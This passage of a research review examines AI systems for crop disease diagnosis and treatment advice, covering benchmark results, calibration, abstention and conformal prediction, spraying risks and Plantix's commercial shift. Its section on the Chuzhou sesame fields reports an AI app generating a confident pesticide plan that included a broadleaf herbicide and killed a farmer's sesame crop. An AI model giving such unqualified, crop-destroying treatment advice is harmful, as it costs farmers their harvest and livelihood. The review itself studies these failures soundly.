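The macro-F1 figures are hard to reconcile with the team's description of the test set as balanced, with about 30 photographs in each category. In a balanced set, macro-F1 should equal the F1 weighted by category size, but the trained model has a macro-F1 of 0.466 and a weighted F1 of 0.655. The team attributes the difference to rare diseases, which would mean that the set wasn't balanced. The calculation may instead have treated every unlisted name in a free-text answer as an extra disease with an F1 of zero. This would also explain why the difference is larger for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has a macro-F1 of 0.141 and a weighted F1 of 0.476. Accuracy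 is therefore the safer basis for comparing these models.

GPT-4o mini got about two thirds of the diagnoses wrong, yet its explanations received ratings almost as high as the best model's. A farmer or extension officer can't tell from a convincing explanation whether the diagnosis is right.

### Looking up symptoms and reference photographs

Training a model takes many labelled photographs, and few exist for minor crops. *SAGE* (2026), by researchers at Iowa State University and New York University, tests giving a general model reference material to consult instead of training it. The researchers collected about 839,000 photographs of 1,251 diseases in 335 crops. For ten crops so far, they have also published symptom descriptions, which a language model extracted from web pages with a supporting quotation for each claim. An agronomist checked the descriptions for five crops and agreed with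 70–90% of the claims. Most of the disagreements were about visible symptoms, which matter most for diagnosis from a photograph.

The model, a version of Claude, then works through each case as an agent, meaning that it decides for itself which material to open next:

1. It examines the photograph and notes the plant part and the symptoms.
2. It opens an index of the diseases that affect that part and sets the others aside.
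3. It reads the symptom descriptions and picks the most likely candidates.
4. It opens up to eight reference photographs, one at a time, starting with one for each leading candidate, and compares each with the photograph it has to diagnose.
5. It names a disease. If the descriptions and the reference photographs point to different diseases, its instructions are to follow the photographs.

The agent tentatively diagnosed frogeye leaf spot in a soybean leaf with small round spots, grey in the middle and reddish-brown at the edge. It then compared the leaf with photographs of eight diseases, ruled out the other seven and correctly confirmed its diagnosis.

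The researchers tested this on 290 photographs of four crops. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet when it answered directly (first column) and when it worked as an agent, with or without reference material (other columns).

| Crop (number of diseases) | Direct answer | Agent, no reference material | Agent, eight photographs | Agent, eight photographs and descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
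| Soybean (25) | 41.9% | 31.1% | 45.9% | 48.6% |
| Maize (30) | 42.0% | 42.0% | 52.3% | 60.2% |
| Tomato (20) | Not tested | 52.3% | 67.0% | 76.1% |
| Mango (4) | 92.5% | 92.5% | 92.5% | 97.5% |

The researchers report an average gain of 16.2 percentage points, 10.0 of them from the reference photographs alone. They measure this against the agent with nothing to consult (second column), which did worse on soybean than a direct answer. Compared with direct answers, the full procedure gained about 10 points on the three crops with results for both. On mango, it got two more of the 40 photographs right.

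Opening the reference photographs one at a time made little difference by itself. On soybean, maize and mango, the model scored an average of 63.3% when the researchers showed it eight random reference photographs at once, and the agent scored 63.6% when it chose its own eight without the written symptom descriptions. Adding the descriptions raised the agent's score to 68.8%, so on these crops they contributed more than the step-by-step comparison.

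The choice of photographs probably helped the descriptions, because before the test a model had compared every photograph with the written symptoms for its label and removed those that didn't match. A farmer's photograph of an unusual case would not be screened this way.

The agent could also match photographs on details other than the disease. In one case it correctly diagnosed anthracnose in maize stalks, but according to its notes, the reference photograph, like the test photograph, showed "dry corn stalks laid on wooden boards over rocks". The same photographer probably took both pictures. The same shortcut misleads classifiers, and it wouldn't work on a farmer's photograph.

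Diagnoses using eight reference photographs cost an average of $0.21 each, which the researchers consider workable for extension officers but less so for routine use by farmers.

### Settling disagreements between vision models

A multimodal model can supplement image classifiers by weighing the answers of two of them. *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, from August 2026, tests this with two vision models, EfficientNet-B3 and ConvNeXt-Tiny. Each returns its three most likely answers for a photograph, with scores. Software combines these in a file with background facts such as the value of the crop. A small multimodal model, either Gemma 4 E4B or Qwen3.5 4B, then uses the photograph and the file to produce a diagnosis with reasons, a risk level and a treatment recommendation.

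In one case, EfficientNet-B3 diagnosed early blight on a tomato leaf with a score of 72%, while ConvNeXt-Tiny classified the same leaf as healthy with a score of 58%. Gemma chose early blight, citing the higher score and the rings of dead tissue in the photograph.

The researchers tested the system on 252 photographs from PlantDoc, a collection of web pictures, and report 68.5% accuracy with Gemma, compared with 63.9% for ConvNeXt-Tiny alone. But they left out the replies that their software couldn't read, and counting those as wrong removes most of the gain.

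| Model | Published accuracy | Unreadable replies | Correct out of 252 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 59.1% | 0 | 149 |
| ConvNeXt-Tiny | 63.9% | 0 | 161 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 68.5% | 14 | 163 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 67.2% | 8 | 164 |

The multimodal models helped on the 105 photographs where the vision models disagreed. The vision model ConvNeXt-Tiny was right on 46 of these, while the multimodal models Gemma and Qwen were right on 50 and 54. The multimodal models lost part of this gain on the other 147 photographs, where the vision models agreed and the multimodal models could only confirm the shared answer or overrule it.

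Gemma and Qwen were usually wrong when they overruled both vision models. The researchers count 22 such cases for Gemma on PlantDoc, and three were right. The 22 probably include Gemma's unreadable replies, because the paper's categories add up to all 252 photographs. A second test, on 715 photographs of tomato plants that a robot took in North Carolina, gives clearer evidence. Qwen overruled both vision models on 54 of these photographs and was right once. Its accuracy was 91.8%, compared with 98.3% for ConvNeXt-Tiny and 98.9% for Gemma.

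The high scores on the robot's photographs are weak evidence of how well a model would do on other farms. The camera took a picture at least once a second, and the researchers divided the pictures at random, so nearly identical views of a plant could end up in both the training and the test set. All the late blight photographs came from one field and all the others from a second, so a model could also have learned to recognise the field instead of the disease.

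The researchers recommend letting the multimodal model choose only from the vision models' top candidates. This would probably prevent most cases where it wrongly overrules the vision models. But it would also prevent the model from naming diseases outside their list, and the ability to do that is one of the main reasons to use a multimodal model.

### Which generation of models did the studies test?

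The newest general models scored in these five studies are GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, both in the Digital Green comparison. PlantInquiryVQA's best model was Gemini 3 Flash, and AgriChain's strongest rival was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The SAGE team gives no version numbers for its Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Gemma 4 E4B and Qwen3.5 4B are recent but small enough to run on a good laptop, so their results are weak evidence of how the largest models perform.

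The closest result for a late-2026 model is Claude Fable 5.2's 84.8% on AgroGround's multiple-choice questions. That isn't comparable with GPT-5.4's 40.4%, because random guessing among four options scores 25%, and the model only has to pick the correct name from the options.

Newer models would probably do better in free text too. In the SAGE tests, Opus was more accurate than Sonnet with the same reference material, and using a stronger model helped more than adding either the descriptions or extra reference photographs.

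## Can a system tell when its diagnosis is unreliable?

A system can only partly tell when its diagnosis is unreliable. Its confidence score can flag many wrong diagnoses when new photographs resemble those used to test the system. The score is a much weaker warning when the photographs differ or when the plant has a disease that is not on the system's list.

### Does 80% confidence mean 80% correct?

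Calibration is the match between a system's stated confidence and how often it is right. If a well-calibrated app gives 100 diagnoses with 80% confidence each, about 80 of them are correct.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort the diagnoses into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. They then average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) defines it as:

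ECE = Σ (n(i) / N) × |accuracy(i) − confidence(i)|

Here n(i) is the number of diagnoses in group i, and N is the total. This invented example has 100 diagnoses in three groups.

| Confidence | Diagnoses | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 50 | 95% | 43 | 86% | 9 points |
| 60% to 90% | 30 | 75% | 18 | 60% | 15 points |
| Below 60% | 20 | 50% | 9 | 45% | 5 points |

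The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10, so the stated confidence is off by ten percentage points on average, and it is too high in every group.

*Understanding Model Calibration* (2025) points out that a low expected calibration error (ECE) does not imply high accuracy. If 70% of leaves have early blight, a system that always answers "early blight, 70%" has an ECE of zero and misses every other disease.

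Even an accurate, well-calibrated classifier makes some confident mistakes. In *CropCop*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) tested a 120-category classifier, compressed to run on phones, on 16,363 photographs. It was right on 98.46% of them, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 1.58%. But 82 of its 252 wrong answers had a confidence above 95%, and 18 of those were above 99%.

Developers can reduce overconfidence with temperature scaling, which divides all the raw scores by the same number before the softmax step. For the tomato leaf with raw scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, dividing by 2 lowers the share for Septoria leaf spot from 78.6% to 59.0%. The diagnosis stays the same because the order of the scores doesn't change. Developers choose the divisor that best fits a set of photographs with known diagnoses.

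That correction may not work on different photographs. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detectors, explains that calibration often fails when the images change, and that temperature scaling assumes they don't. In *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a classifier of digit images calibrated on two collections had an ECE of about 1.5% on those collections and 16.2% on a third. Ahmed and Abbas limit their calibration result to their own collection, and did not test the classifier on photographs from unfamiliar farms.

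Risk labels need the same check. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, the multimodal model Qwen labelled too many cases as critical, which could lead to unnecessary and costly treatment. The researchers recommend comparing these labels with known disease rates before anyone acts on them.

### Confident about a disease it has never seen

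Softmax shares always add to 100%, and they depend only on the differences between the raw scores. Suppose a tomato leaf with an unlisted disease gets raw scores of −1.0, −2.5 and −4.0. All three are low, which suggests none of the listed diseases fits well. But the differences are the same as for the Septoria leaf, so softmax again gives 78.6% to Septoria.

An energy score keeps the information that softmax discards:

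E = −log Σ exp(z(j))

E is −4.2 for the Septoria leaf and 0.8 for the leaf with the unlisted disease. A higher E means the photograph is less like those the classifier was trained on.

In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier on apple leaves in five categories, then showed it pictures of cars, textures and flowers. The table gives the chance that each method rates a random car or flower as stranger than a random apple leaf. Random guessing would score 0.5.

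| Method | Balanced accuracy on apple leaves | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 93.4% | 0.48 | 0.42 |
| Energy score, same classifier | 93.4% | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| Separate yes-or-no question for each disease | 94.2% | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Energy score after further training | 92.3% | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Extra category for "none of these" | 94.4% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Shah's classifier was good at identifying apple diseases, but its softmax confidence was useless for detecting pictures of cars and flowers. Shah gives two figures for flowers, 0.42 and 0.58. They add up to 1, so one calculation probably had the score reversed, but neither figure is much better than chance. The energy score did no better until Shah trained the classifier further to give 1,600 unrelated pictures higher energy scores than apple leaves.

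The extra category worked best, but Shah leaves it out of the comparison because developers rarely have labelled examples of unknown inputs from the start. That reason is weak, because the energy method was trained on the same 1,600 pictures. The energy method's real advantage is that developers can apply it to a finished classifier.

An unfamiliar disease on a familiar crop is much harder for a model to reject than an unrelated image, such as a photograph of a car. Jansi and Kavitha (2026), in *PEOS-Net*, trained a model on eight tomato categories from PlantVillage and held back two other tomato diseases. They set a threshold on the model's energy score that should have accepted about 95% of photographs from the known categories. The model accepted 741 of 1,000 photographs of the two unseen diseases and assigned each to one of the known categories.

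Jansi and Kavitha got better results by adding a second measure, the distance between a new photograph and the average of each known category. But to catch 95% of the photographs of unseen diseases, the combined system would also have to reject about 49% of the photographs of known categories. With softmax confidence, the figure would be about 64%. These results may be optimistic, because the team tuned the combined score on other photographs of the same two "unknown" diseases. All the photographs were also taken in PlantVillage's controlled conditions.

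Calibration doesn't solve the problem of detecting unknown diseases. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) tested an electronic nose that identifies root diseases by smell and found that temperature scaling, a calibration method, did not fix this.

### Answering only above a threshold

Abstention is a system's refusal to give a diagnosis or a recommendation when it is unsure. The simplest version works as follows:

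1. Developers run the system on photographs with known diagnoses that were not in its training set, and record its confidence in each answer.
2. They choose a threshold that gives acceptable accuracy.
3. The system gives its diagnosis if its confidence in a new photograph reaches the threshold.
4. Otherwise it passes the photograph to a person.

Applied to the 100 invented diagnoses above, a higher threshold gives fewer but more accurate answers.

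| Threshold | Share answered | Accuracy of the answers | Wrong answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 70% | 30 |
| 60% | 80% | 76% | 19 |
| 90% | 50% | 86% | 7 |

At the 90% threshold, a person has to review 50 photographs, 27 of which the system had already diagnosed correctly. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) uses crop disease as an example of a task where it is acceptable for a model to abstain because people can examine the ambiguous images, but this is only true where someone is available to do so.

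Zhong, Iqbal and Zhang (2025) tested such a filter on 910 PlantVillage photographs of grape leaves. Discarding answers below 80% confidence raised one classifier's accuracy from 88.90% to 93.27%, but removed 13.52% of its answers. By those figures, the filter removed 48 wrong answers and 75 correct ones.

The filter can't remove mistakes that a classifier makes with high confidence. It raised the accuracy of another model in the study, ResNet50, from 72.20% to 82.24%, but of the 89 answers it kept for leaves with black rot, only three were right and 78 named another disease, black measles.

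Ahmed and Abbas's results show where a threshold stops being useful. They set their thresholds on separate photographs, then applied them to the test set. The last column is calculated from their percentages.

| Share answered | Accuracy of the answers | Wrong answers left |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 98.46% | 252 |
| 97.90% | 99.41% | about 95 |
| 94.82% | 99.67% | about 51 |
| 89.90% | 99.68% | about 47 |
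| 79.72% | 99.68% | about 42 |

Sending the least certain 5% of photographs to a person would catch about 200 of the 252 errors. Sending another 15%, nearly 2,500 photographs, would catch only about nine more. The classifier makes the remaining mistakes with high confidence, so a threshold can't separate them from correct answers. Ahmed and Abbas don't recommend any of these thresholds for use on farms.

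### A list of candidates instead of one name

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible diseases, which is larger when the classifier's confidence is lower. The developer chooses the coverage rate, the share of cases in which the set should include the correct disease, such as 90%.

The method needs calibration photographs with known diagnoses that the classifier hasn't trained on. For each one, the software subtracts the share that the classifier gave to the correct disease from 1, so a high result means that the classifier did badly. It then sorts the results from lowest to highest. With 99 photographs and a coverage rate of 90%, the 90th result becomes the cut-off, q. For a new photograph x, the set contains every disease y that meets this condition:

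1 − p(y | x) ≤ q

If q is 0.85, the set includes every disease with a share of at least 15%. For the tomato leaf, it includes Septoria leaf spot (78.6%) and early blight (17.5%) but not bacterial spot (3.9%). This set is still useful to the grower because the same fungicide works on both diseases.

The coverage rate is an average over all cases, so a system can reach 90% overall and still miss a rare disease most of the time. *Uncertainty quantification for probabilistic machine learning in earth observation using conformal prediction* also notes that a set containing every category would meet the target, but such a set would be useless for diagnosis.

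The guarantee holds only if new photographs and calibration photographs are exchangeable, meaning that swapping them would make no statistical difference. Farm photographs often don't meet this condition because they come from different cameras and regions, or show diseases at different rates. Coverage can then fall well below 90% without any warning in the output. If the plant's disease isn't on the classifier's list, no prediction set can contain it.

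Xie, Zhang and Li (2026), in *MRC-Net*, tested a version of the method on three collections of leaf photographs, aiming for 90% coverage.

| Collection | First answer correct | Sets with the correct disease | Average number of names |
|---|---|---|---|
| NGLD (grape leaves) | 98.9% | 89.7% | 1.03 |
| PlantVillage | 98.0% | 90.1% | 1.06 |
| PlantDoc | 38.9% | 90.8% | 2.68 |

The sets were longer on the difficult PlantDoc photographs, as they should be. But the grape figures contradict one another. Xie and colleagues report that 97.3% of the grape sets contained only one name, which must be the classifier's first answer. The first answer was right on 98.9% of photographs, so at least 96% of the sets should have contained the correct disease. The PlantVillage figures have the same problem, so the PlantDoc result may be unreliable too.

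The calibration and test photographs came from the same collection each time, so the study doesn't measure coverage on photographs from a new source, as farmers' photographs usually are.

### Does a model reject the wrong disease name?

Farmers often have their own guess and may ask how to treat "the late blight" on a leaf that has something else. AgroGround, the benchmark by Alshehhi and colleagues, tests a similar situation by giving a model a photograph and the name of a disease or other target to draw boxes around. If the target isn't in the photograph, the correct response is an empty list.

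The table shows how often each model returned an empty list. In the last column, the name was correct, so an empty list was a mistake.

| Model | Healthy plant | Wrong name | Correct name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 92.5% | 77.4% | 10.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.7% | 75.1% | 7.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 89.1% | 67.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.4% | 26.5% | 1.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 39.0% | 23.5% | 0.9% |
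| Small model trained by the researchers | 94.1% | 28.6% | 4.9% |

The small model had learned from healthy plants when to return an empty list, but this helped little when a diseased plant came with the wrong disease name. On the same photographs, it rejected 36.7% of wrong names picked at random but only 25.4% of wrong names from the same crop. The commercial models also did worse with names from the same crop, which are the ones a farmer is likely to suggest.

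Training on wrong names raised the small model's rejection rate for wrong names to 52–62%. The model then also rejected the correct name on 10–16% of the photographs, up from about 5%.

The best commercial models may be close to the highest score the test allows. The pathologist who checked a sample of 99 photographs from the benchmark agreed that the "wrong" disease was not visible in 81.8% of them. A model that always agreed with the pathologist would therefore score about 82%.

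### Asking the same model several times

Multimodal models can give different answers to the same question because they pick words partly at random. Self-consistency methods sample several answers, convert each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and keep the answer that is most similar on average to the others.

In *Self-Consistency in Vision-Language Models for Precision Agriculture*, Gupta, Mangla and colleagues (2025) tested self-consistency with a small model, PaliGemma, on 90 photographs of maize leaves from farmers. The score for diagnosis rose from 82.2% with a single answer to 87.8% with this method, and the score for treatment advice rose from 27.8% to 43.3%.

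These two gains come from different settings. With five sampled answers, diagnosis scored 87.8% and treatment advice scored 35.6%. With 20 sampled answers, diagnosis scored 84.4% and treatment advice scored 43.3%. With only 90 photographs, the gain in diagnosis to 87.8% amounts to five more correct diagnoses.

The diagnosis score also doesn't show whether the model can tell diseases apart, because every photograph in the test and training sets showed maize leaf blight. An answer could still lose marks for details such as the severity of the infection.

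Another language model, o1-mini, scored the answers by comparing each with a reference text, and no agronomist scored them. o1-mini had also produced the reference texts by rewriting the farmers' original chats. The software that picks the central answer was trained on o1-mini's scores, so the method may partly have learned what o1-mini marks as correct.

A follow-up by Gupta, Desai and Greer (2025), *Agro-Consensus*, tested 800 PlantVillage photographs of 14 crops. When the software produced ten answers for each photograph and picked the central one, it was correct for 83.1% of photographs, compared with 77.5% for a single answer. When it sorted 15 answers into four groups and took the central one from each, at least one of the four was correct for 94.0% of photographs, though the farmer would still have to choose among them.

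Before comparing the answers, the software removed those that named the wrong crop, on the assumption that the farmer could confirm which crop it was. The study doesn't separate the effect of this filter from the effect of picking the central answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the reference texts, and o1-mini was again the judge.

### Why agreement doesn't prove a diagnosis

Agreement among several answers is strong evidence only when they come from sources that make different mistakes. Suppose there are two possible diseases and each answer has a 70% chance of being right. If the mistakes were independent, the majority of five answers would be right 84% of the time. But five answers from one model share the same training and the same photograph. If the model has learned to mistake bacterial spot for Septoria, all five may name Septoria, and the majority will be no more reliable than a single answer.

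The central answer can be a weak signal. In the maize study, fewer than a third of the sampled treatment answers were correct. Picking the central answer helped, perhaps because correct answers resembled one another more than wrong ones did, but the central answer was still wrong more than half the time.

Checking a diagnosis against a different model's answer helps more, though models with similar training can make the same mistakes. Ahmed and Abbas compared their compressed classifier with the larger one that had helped to train it. The two gave different answers on 240 photographs, and the compressed classifier was wrong on 143 of those. On another 109 photographs, both gave the same wrong answer. A system that sent photographs for human review only when the two answers differed would therefore miss 109 of the compressed classifier's 252 errors.

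## What can go wrong when a diagnosis leads to spraying?

Spraying can go wrong in two ways. In a wrong-cause error, the farmer treats the plant for a problem it doesn't have, such as a fungus when the cause is a virus. In a wrong-treatment error, the diagnosis is right but the product, dose, timing or mixture is wrong, or the crop didn't need spraying. Better diagnosis from photographs can prevent only wrong-cause errors.

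| What is wrong | Example | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | A grower sprays a fungicide on tomatoes with yellow leaf curl virus | The virus keeps spreading |
| Product | A grower sprays a triazole fungicide on tomato late blight | Most triazoles don't control late blight, so the disease continues |
| Dose | A grower doubles the copper dose on tomatoes with bacterial spot | The copper scorches the leaves |
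| Growth stage | A farmer sprays a herbicide on rice seedlings that are too young | The herbicide injures the rice |
| Mixture | An apple grower mixes sulphur with spray oil | The mixture burns the leaves |
| Pre-harvest interval, the minimum number of days between the last spray and harvest | A grower sprays scallions for aphids and harvests them too soon | The scallions exceed the legal residue limit |
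| Need to spray | A grower treats a few Septoria spots on tomatoes just before the last harvest | The grower pays for a spray that saves no fruit |

### Injury that looks like disease

A diagnosis is most likely to mistake the cause when an abiotic disorder looks like an infection, as zinc deficiency in citrus looks like huanglongbing. Pesticides can cause such disorders themselves. In *乙氧磺隆对烟草的早期药害症状识别及风险管控*, 苗, 李 and colleagues (2024) studied ethoxysulfuron, a herbicide widely used where Chinese farmers alternate tobacco with rice. In field trials, its residues turned tobacco leaves yellow and puckered, stunted the plants and in severe cases killed them. In pot experiments, higher doses did more damage.

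A chemical sprayed on the previous crop can make tobacco leaves yellow and puckered, as several viruses do. A farmer who mistakes this injury for a disease may spray a plant that the chemical has already weakened. The best clue is what the farmer sprayed on the previous crop, which a photograph can't show.

### The right problem, the wrong treatment

Small differences in timing can determine whether a product is safe for the crop. 刘, 李 and colleagues (2022), in *氯氟吡啶酯对不同品种水稻安全性的研究*, tested the rice herbicide florpyrauxifen-benzyl on potted plants of 32 varieties from north-eastern China. They found 22 varieties sensitive when sprayed at two to three leaves, but only nine at three to four leaves. At 22.5 grams or more of active ingredient per hectare, the herbicide cut the yield of sensitive varieties significantly more than that of tolerant ones. Safe advice therefore depends on the variety,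 growth stage and dose, and a photograph may show the growth stage but rarely the variety.

Growers made spraying mistakes before they had chatbots. In *作物藥害的發生與診斷*, an older Taiwanese article on crop injury, 蔣 attributes most cases to human error. The usual reasons are too high a dose, products that don't mix safely and changes in a product's activity. Fruit and vegetable growers are at particular risk because they spray often and tend to combine products. According to the article, products are quite safe if growers keep to the approved crops and methods.

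### The sesame fields in Chuzhou

In July 2026, spraying based on an AI-generated plan killed about 25 acres of sesame near Chuzhou, in China's Anhui province. The earliest available report, *农户按AI给的办法喷农药，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), appeared in 新快报 (New Express) on 1 August. It reprints a story by the outlet Litchi News, whose reporter had read the farmer's chat history.

The farmer, a 67-year-old surnamed Wu, had started using an AI app more than a year earlier. He doubted its advice at first, but the answers on spraying and fertiliser seemed sound, and he came to rely on them completely. On 10 July he asked the app about his sesame. It generated a "complete plan" for drone spraying against weeds and insects, with four chemicals. Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds* gives their English names:

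- haloxyfop-P, a herbicide that kills grasses
- fomesafen, a herbicide that kills broadleaf weeds
- thiamethoxam, an insecticide
- an insecticide based on emamectin

Wu mixed them and sprayed the whole field. By the next day the weeds were dying, and the sesame was dying faster. When he asked the app why, it answered that fomesafen had killed the crop.

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* (2026) reports that sesame is itself a broadleaf plant. Soybean is too, but it can break fomesafen down before the herbicide does serious damage. A nearby pesticide shop said that fomesafen is for soybean fields and that farmers must not spray it on sesame. An agricultural technician added that farcmers can use it in some other crops, but only if they aim it at the weeds. Using a drone made the wrong choice of product more harmful, because a drone sprays everything from above.

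The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) puts the loss at 150,000 yuan, or about 1,000 yuan for each of Wu's 150 mu (a Chinese unit of land). The damage may also limit what he can plant next. *2025年春耕备耕植保工作要点*, guidance from Heilongjiang province's agriculture department, advises farmers who have used high doses of fomesafen not to plant crops including maize, rice, potatoes and vegetables for a year. New Express doesn't give Wu's dose, and Anhui is much warmer than Heilongjiang, so the herbicide should break down faster there.

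Small print at the top of the chat warned that AI answers may contain mistakes and that users should check them, but Wu had never noticed it. He told the reporter that one reminder in the answer itself would have prevented the loss. The company's customer service replied that the app had no knowledge base of its own and drew on public information from the web. Staff recorded his claim and promised to find out which web page had caused the error.

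百姓关注's *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026) identifies the app as the chatbot Doubao, but according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1654*, nobody has publicly confirmed the product. Many other outlets covered the case, but most repeated the Litchi News story, so they add little confirmation, and some introduced errors. The OECD's *AI-Generated Pesticide Advice Destroys 150 Acres of Sesame in Anhui* (2026) confuses mu with acres, which makes the field six times too large. Tom's Hardware relied on machine translation and calls fomesafen "flusulfasulfaether", which farmers could not look up.

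The case concerned weeds and insects, not disease, and the reports do not mention a photograph, so it is evidence about AI treatment advice rather than diagnosis from images. A perfect diagnosis would not have saved the crop, because the app had the right crop (the plan's title included sesame) and nobody disputes that the field had weeds.

### Losing time and money

A farmer who treats the wrong cause pays for a useless product and also loses time. Suppose 2% of a grower's tomato plants have yellow leaf curl virus, and the number of infected plants doubles every week. The grower mistakes the virus for a fungal disease, sprays a fungicide twice, a week apart, and waits another week to see whether it worked. By then, 8% of the plants are infected. Removing the infected plants at the start would have meant losing 2% of the crop.

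Failing to spray when a crop needs it can also do harm. A grower who mistakes a fungal disease for a nutrient deficiency may buy fertiliser while the fungus reaches the upper leaves, which a protective spray could have saved.

### Breeding resistance

A pesticide's mode of action is the way it kills its target. Repeatedly spraying pesticides with the same mode of action breeds resistance because the few individuals that survive produce the next generation. If each spray kills 95% of ordinary fungal spores but no resistant ones, it makes resistant spores 20 times more common relative to ordinary ones.

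| Sprays | Share of spores that are resistant |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 0.2% |
| 2 | 4% |
| 3 | 44% |
| 4 | 94% |

Resistance usually spreads more slowly than this in real fields, because resistant strains often grow less well and non-resistant spores blow in from other fields. But there too, the product seems to work until it suddenly fails. Changing brands doesn't help if both brands have the same mode of action.

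An app could speed up resistance by giving the same advice to every farmer in a district with the same diagnosis. It could also slow resistance by tracking what each farmer has used and recommending a pesticide with a different mode of action next time. Resistance can also lead farmers to spray more. In India, farmers facing resistant insects apply ever larger quantities of pesticide, according to *This app set out to fight pesticides* (2024), an investigation of Plantix by the non-profit newsroom FERN.

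### Residues and poisoning

Food inspectors find pesticide residues that probably result from high doses or bad timing. *部分不合格项目小知识*, an explanation of failed food tests by Nanjing's market regulator (南京市市场监督管理局), covers scallions with more than the legal 0.3 milligrams per kilogram of thiamethoxam, one of the insecticides in the Chuzhou plan. The regulator says growers probably raised the dose to control pests quickly or ignored the pre-harvest interval. Another of its notices gives the same explanations for a related insecticide, clothianidin, in papaya, ginger and bananas. These explanations are plausible, but they don't come from farm visits.

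Limits on pesticide residue depend heavily on the crop. For clothianidin, China allows 0.2 milligrams per kilogram in ginger but only 0.01 in papaya. A residue of 0.05 milligrams per kilogram would be legal in ginger but five times the limit for papaya. A papaya grower who follows chatbot advice meant for ginger could be left with an unsaleable harvest.

People who spray are the most exposed, and they often work without protective clothing. Even small amounts of the common insecticide chlorpyrifos can cause nausea, headaches and blurred vision in adults, according to FERN. Unnecessary spraying exposes farmers to this risk for no benefit.

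The number of poisonings is very uncertain. FERN's figure, that pesticides poison 44% of farmers each year, matches an estimate in *The global distribution of acute unintentional pesticide poisoning* (2020), which the journal BMC Public Health retracted in 2024. The paper had treated some surveys that didn't state a period as covering a single year. Its authors, who had listed affiliations with a network opposed to pesticides, contested the retraction through a lawyer, according to Retraction Watch's *Journal pulls pesticide article a year after authors engaged lawyer* (2024). The paper's abstract also cites a World Health Organization estimate of about one million accidental poisonings and 20,000 deaths a year, but that dates from 1990. None of these figures measures how many poisonings result from wrong diagnoses.

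### When is a spray worth it?

A farmer rarely knows for certain what is wrong with a crop, so the practical question is how sure to be before spraying. The answer depends on four quantities:

- C is the cost of the spray, including labour.
- H is the further harm it does, such as risks to health, residues and resistance, expressed in money.
- L is the avoidable loss, which is what the disease will cost if the farmer does nothing.
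- k is the efficacy, the share of that loss that the spray prevents.

If p is the probability that the crop has the disease, spraying saves p × L × k on average. It costs C + H whether or not the disease is there. Spraying is therefore worthwhile when:

p > (C + H) / (L × k)

Suppose C is 40, H is 40, L is 200 and k is 0.8. The threshold is 80/160, or 0.5, so the farmer should spray only if the disease is more likely than not. If the farmer ignores H, the threshold falls to 40/160, or 0.25.

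| Probability of disease | Average saving | Net result, counting H | Net result, ignoring H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 32 | −48 | −8 |
| 35% | 56 | −24 | +16 |
| 60% | 96 | +16 | +56 |
| 90% | 144 | +64 | +104 |

At 35%, spraying is worthwhile for the farmer but does more harm than good overall. Much of the harm, H, falls on other people, such as neighbours whose fungicides stop working. A pesticide seller bears neither the cost nor most of the harm.

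The spray's efficacy matters as much as the diagnosis. If the disease is so advanced that spraying would prevent only 40% of the loss, the probability threshold for spraying rises to 80/80, or 1, and spraying isn't worthwhile even when the diagnosis is certain. Fungicides don't work against viruses, so no probability of a viral disease could justify spraying one.

The probability that matters when choosing a spray is the chance that it will work on whatever the plant has, which may be higher than the app's confidence in its top diagnosis. If an app gives 45% to Septoria leaf spot, 35% to early blight and 20% to bacterial spot, chlorothalonil has an 80% chance of helping because it works on the first two.

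These figures hold only if the app's stated confidence matches how often it is right in the farmer's own fields. In the earlier example of a disease that affects 5% of plants, only 32% of positive results were correct. That is enough to justify spraying if the farmer leaves H out of the calculation, but not if the farmer includes it.

The formula also shows when to seek a second opinion. At a 50% chance of disease, spraying and not spraying have the same average result. With a perfect test, the farmer would spray only when the disease is present, gaining 80 in half of cases, or 40 on average. A test would therefore be worth up to 40 if the result arrived before the disease spread. At 90%, always spraying gains 64 on average and a perfect test would raise that to 72, so it would be worth only 8.

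### Plantix and the sale of pesticides

Critics of Plantix argue that it went from a tool for reducing pesticide use to one for selling pesticides. According to FERN, Plantix co-founder Simone Strey said in 2016 that the app would help the environment by reducing pesticide use. The team also promoted prevention and alternatives such as garlic tea and wasps that eat pests. But farmers opened the app only when they already had a problem, and the company needed income to satisfy its investors.

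At first the app suggested active ingredients but no brands, and left the farmer to work out the dose with a shop or an extension officer. Around 2018, the company began planning a marketplace that would suggest a branded pesticide and link the farmer to a local seller. By 2020, it was buying pesticides in bulk from manufacturers such as Bayer and Syngenta and selling them to shops. HELM, a Hamburg distributor of chemicals and crop protection products, invested in 2020 and announced in April 2023 that it had become the majority shareholder (HELM, 2023).

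Alfonso Mateo Penas, then the only plant pathologist on the staff, told FERN that before the marketplace opened he had proposed that the app ask farmers about the weather, the planting schedule and the harvest date, and request photographs of other diseased plants in the field. More photographs could have prevented some errors about the cause of the damage, and the harvest date is needed to respect the pre-harvest interval. The founders rejected the proposal because it would take too long and might drive away impatient farmers. Penas left in 2019.

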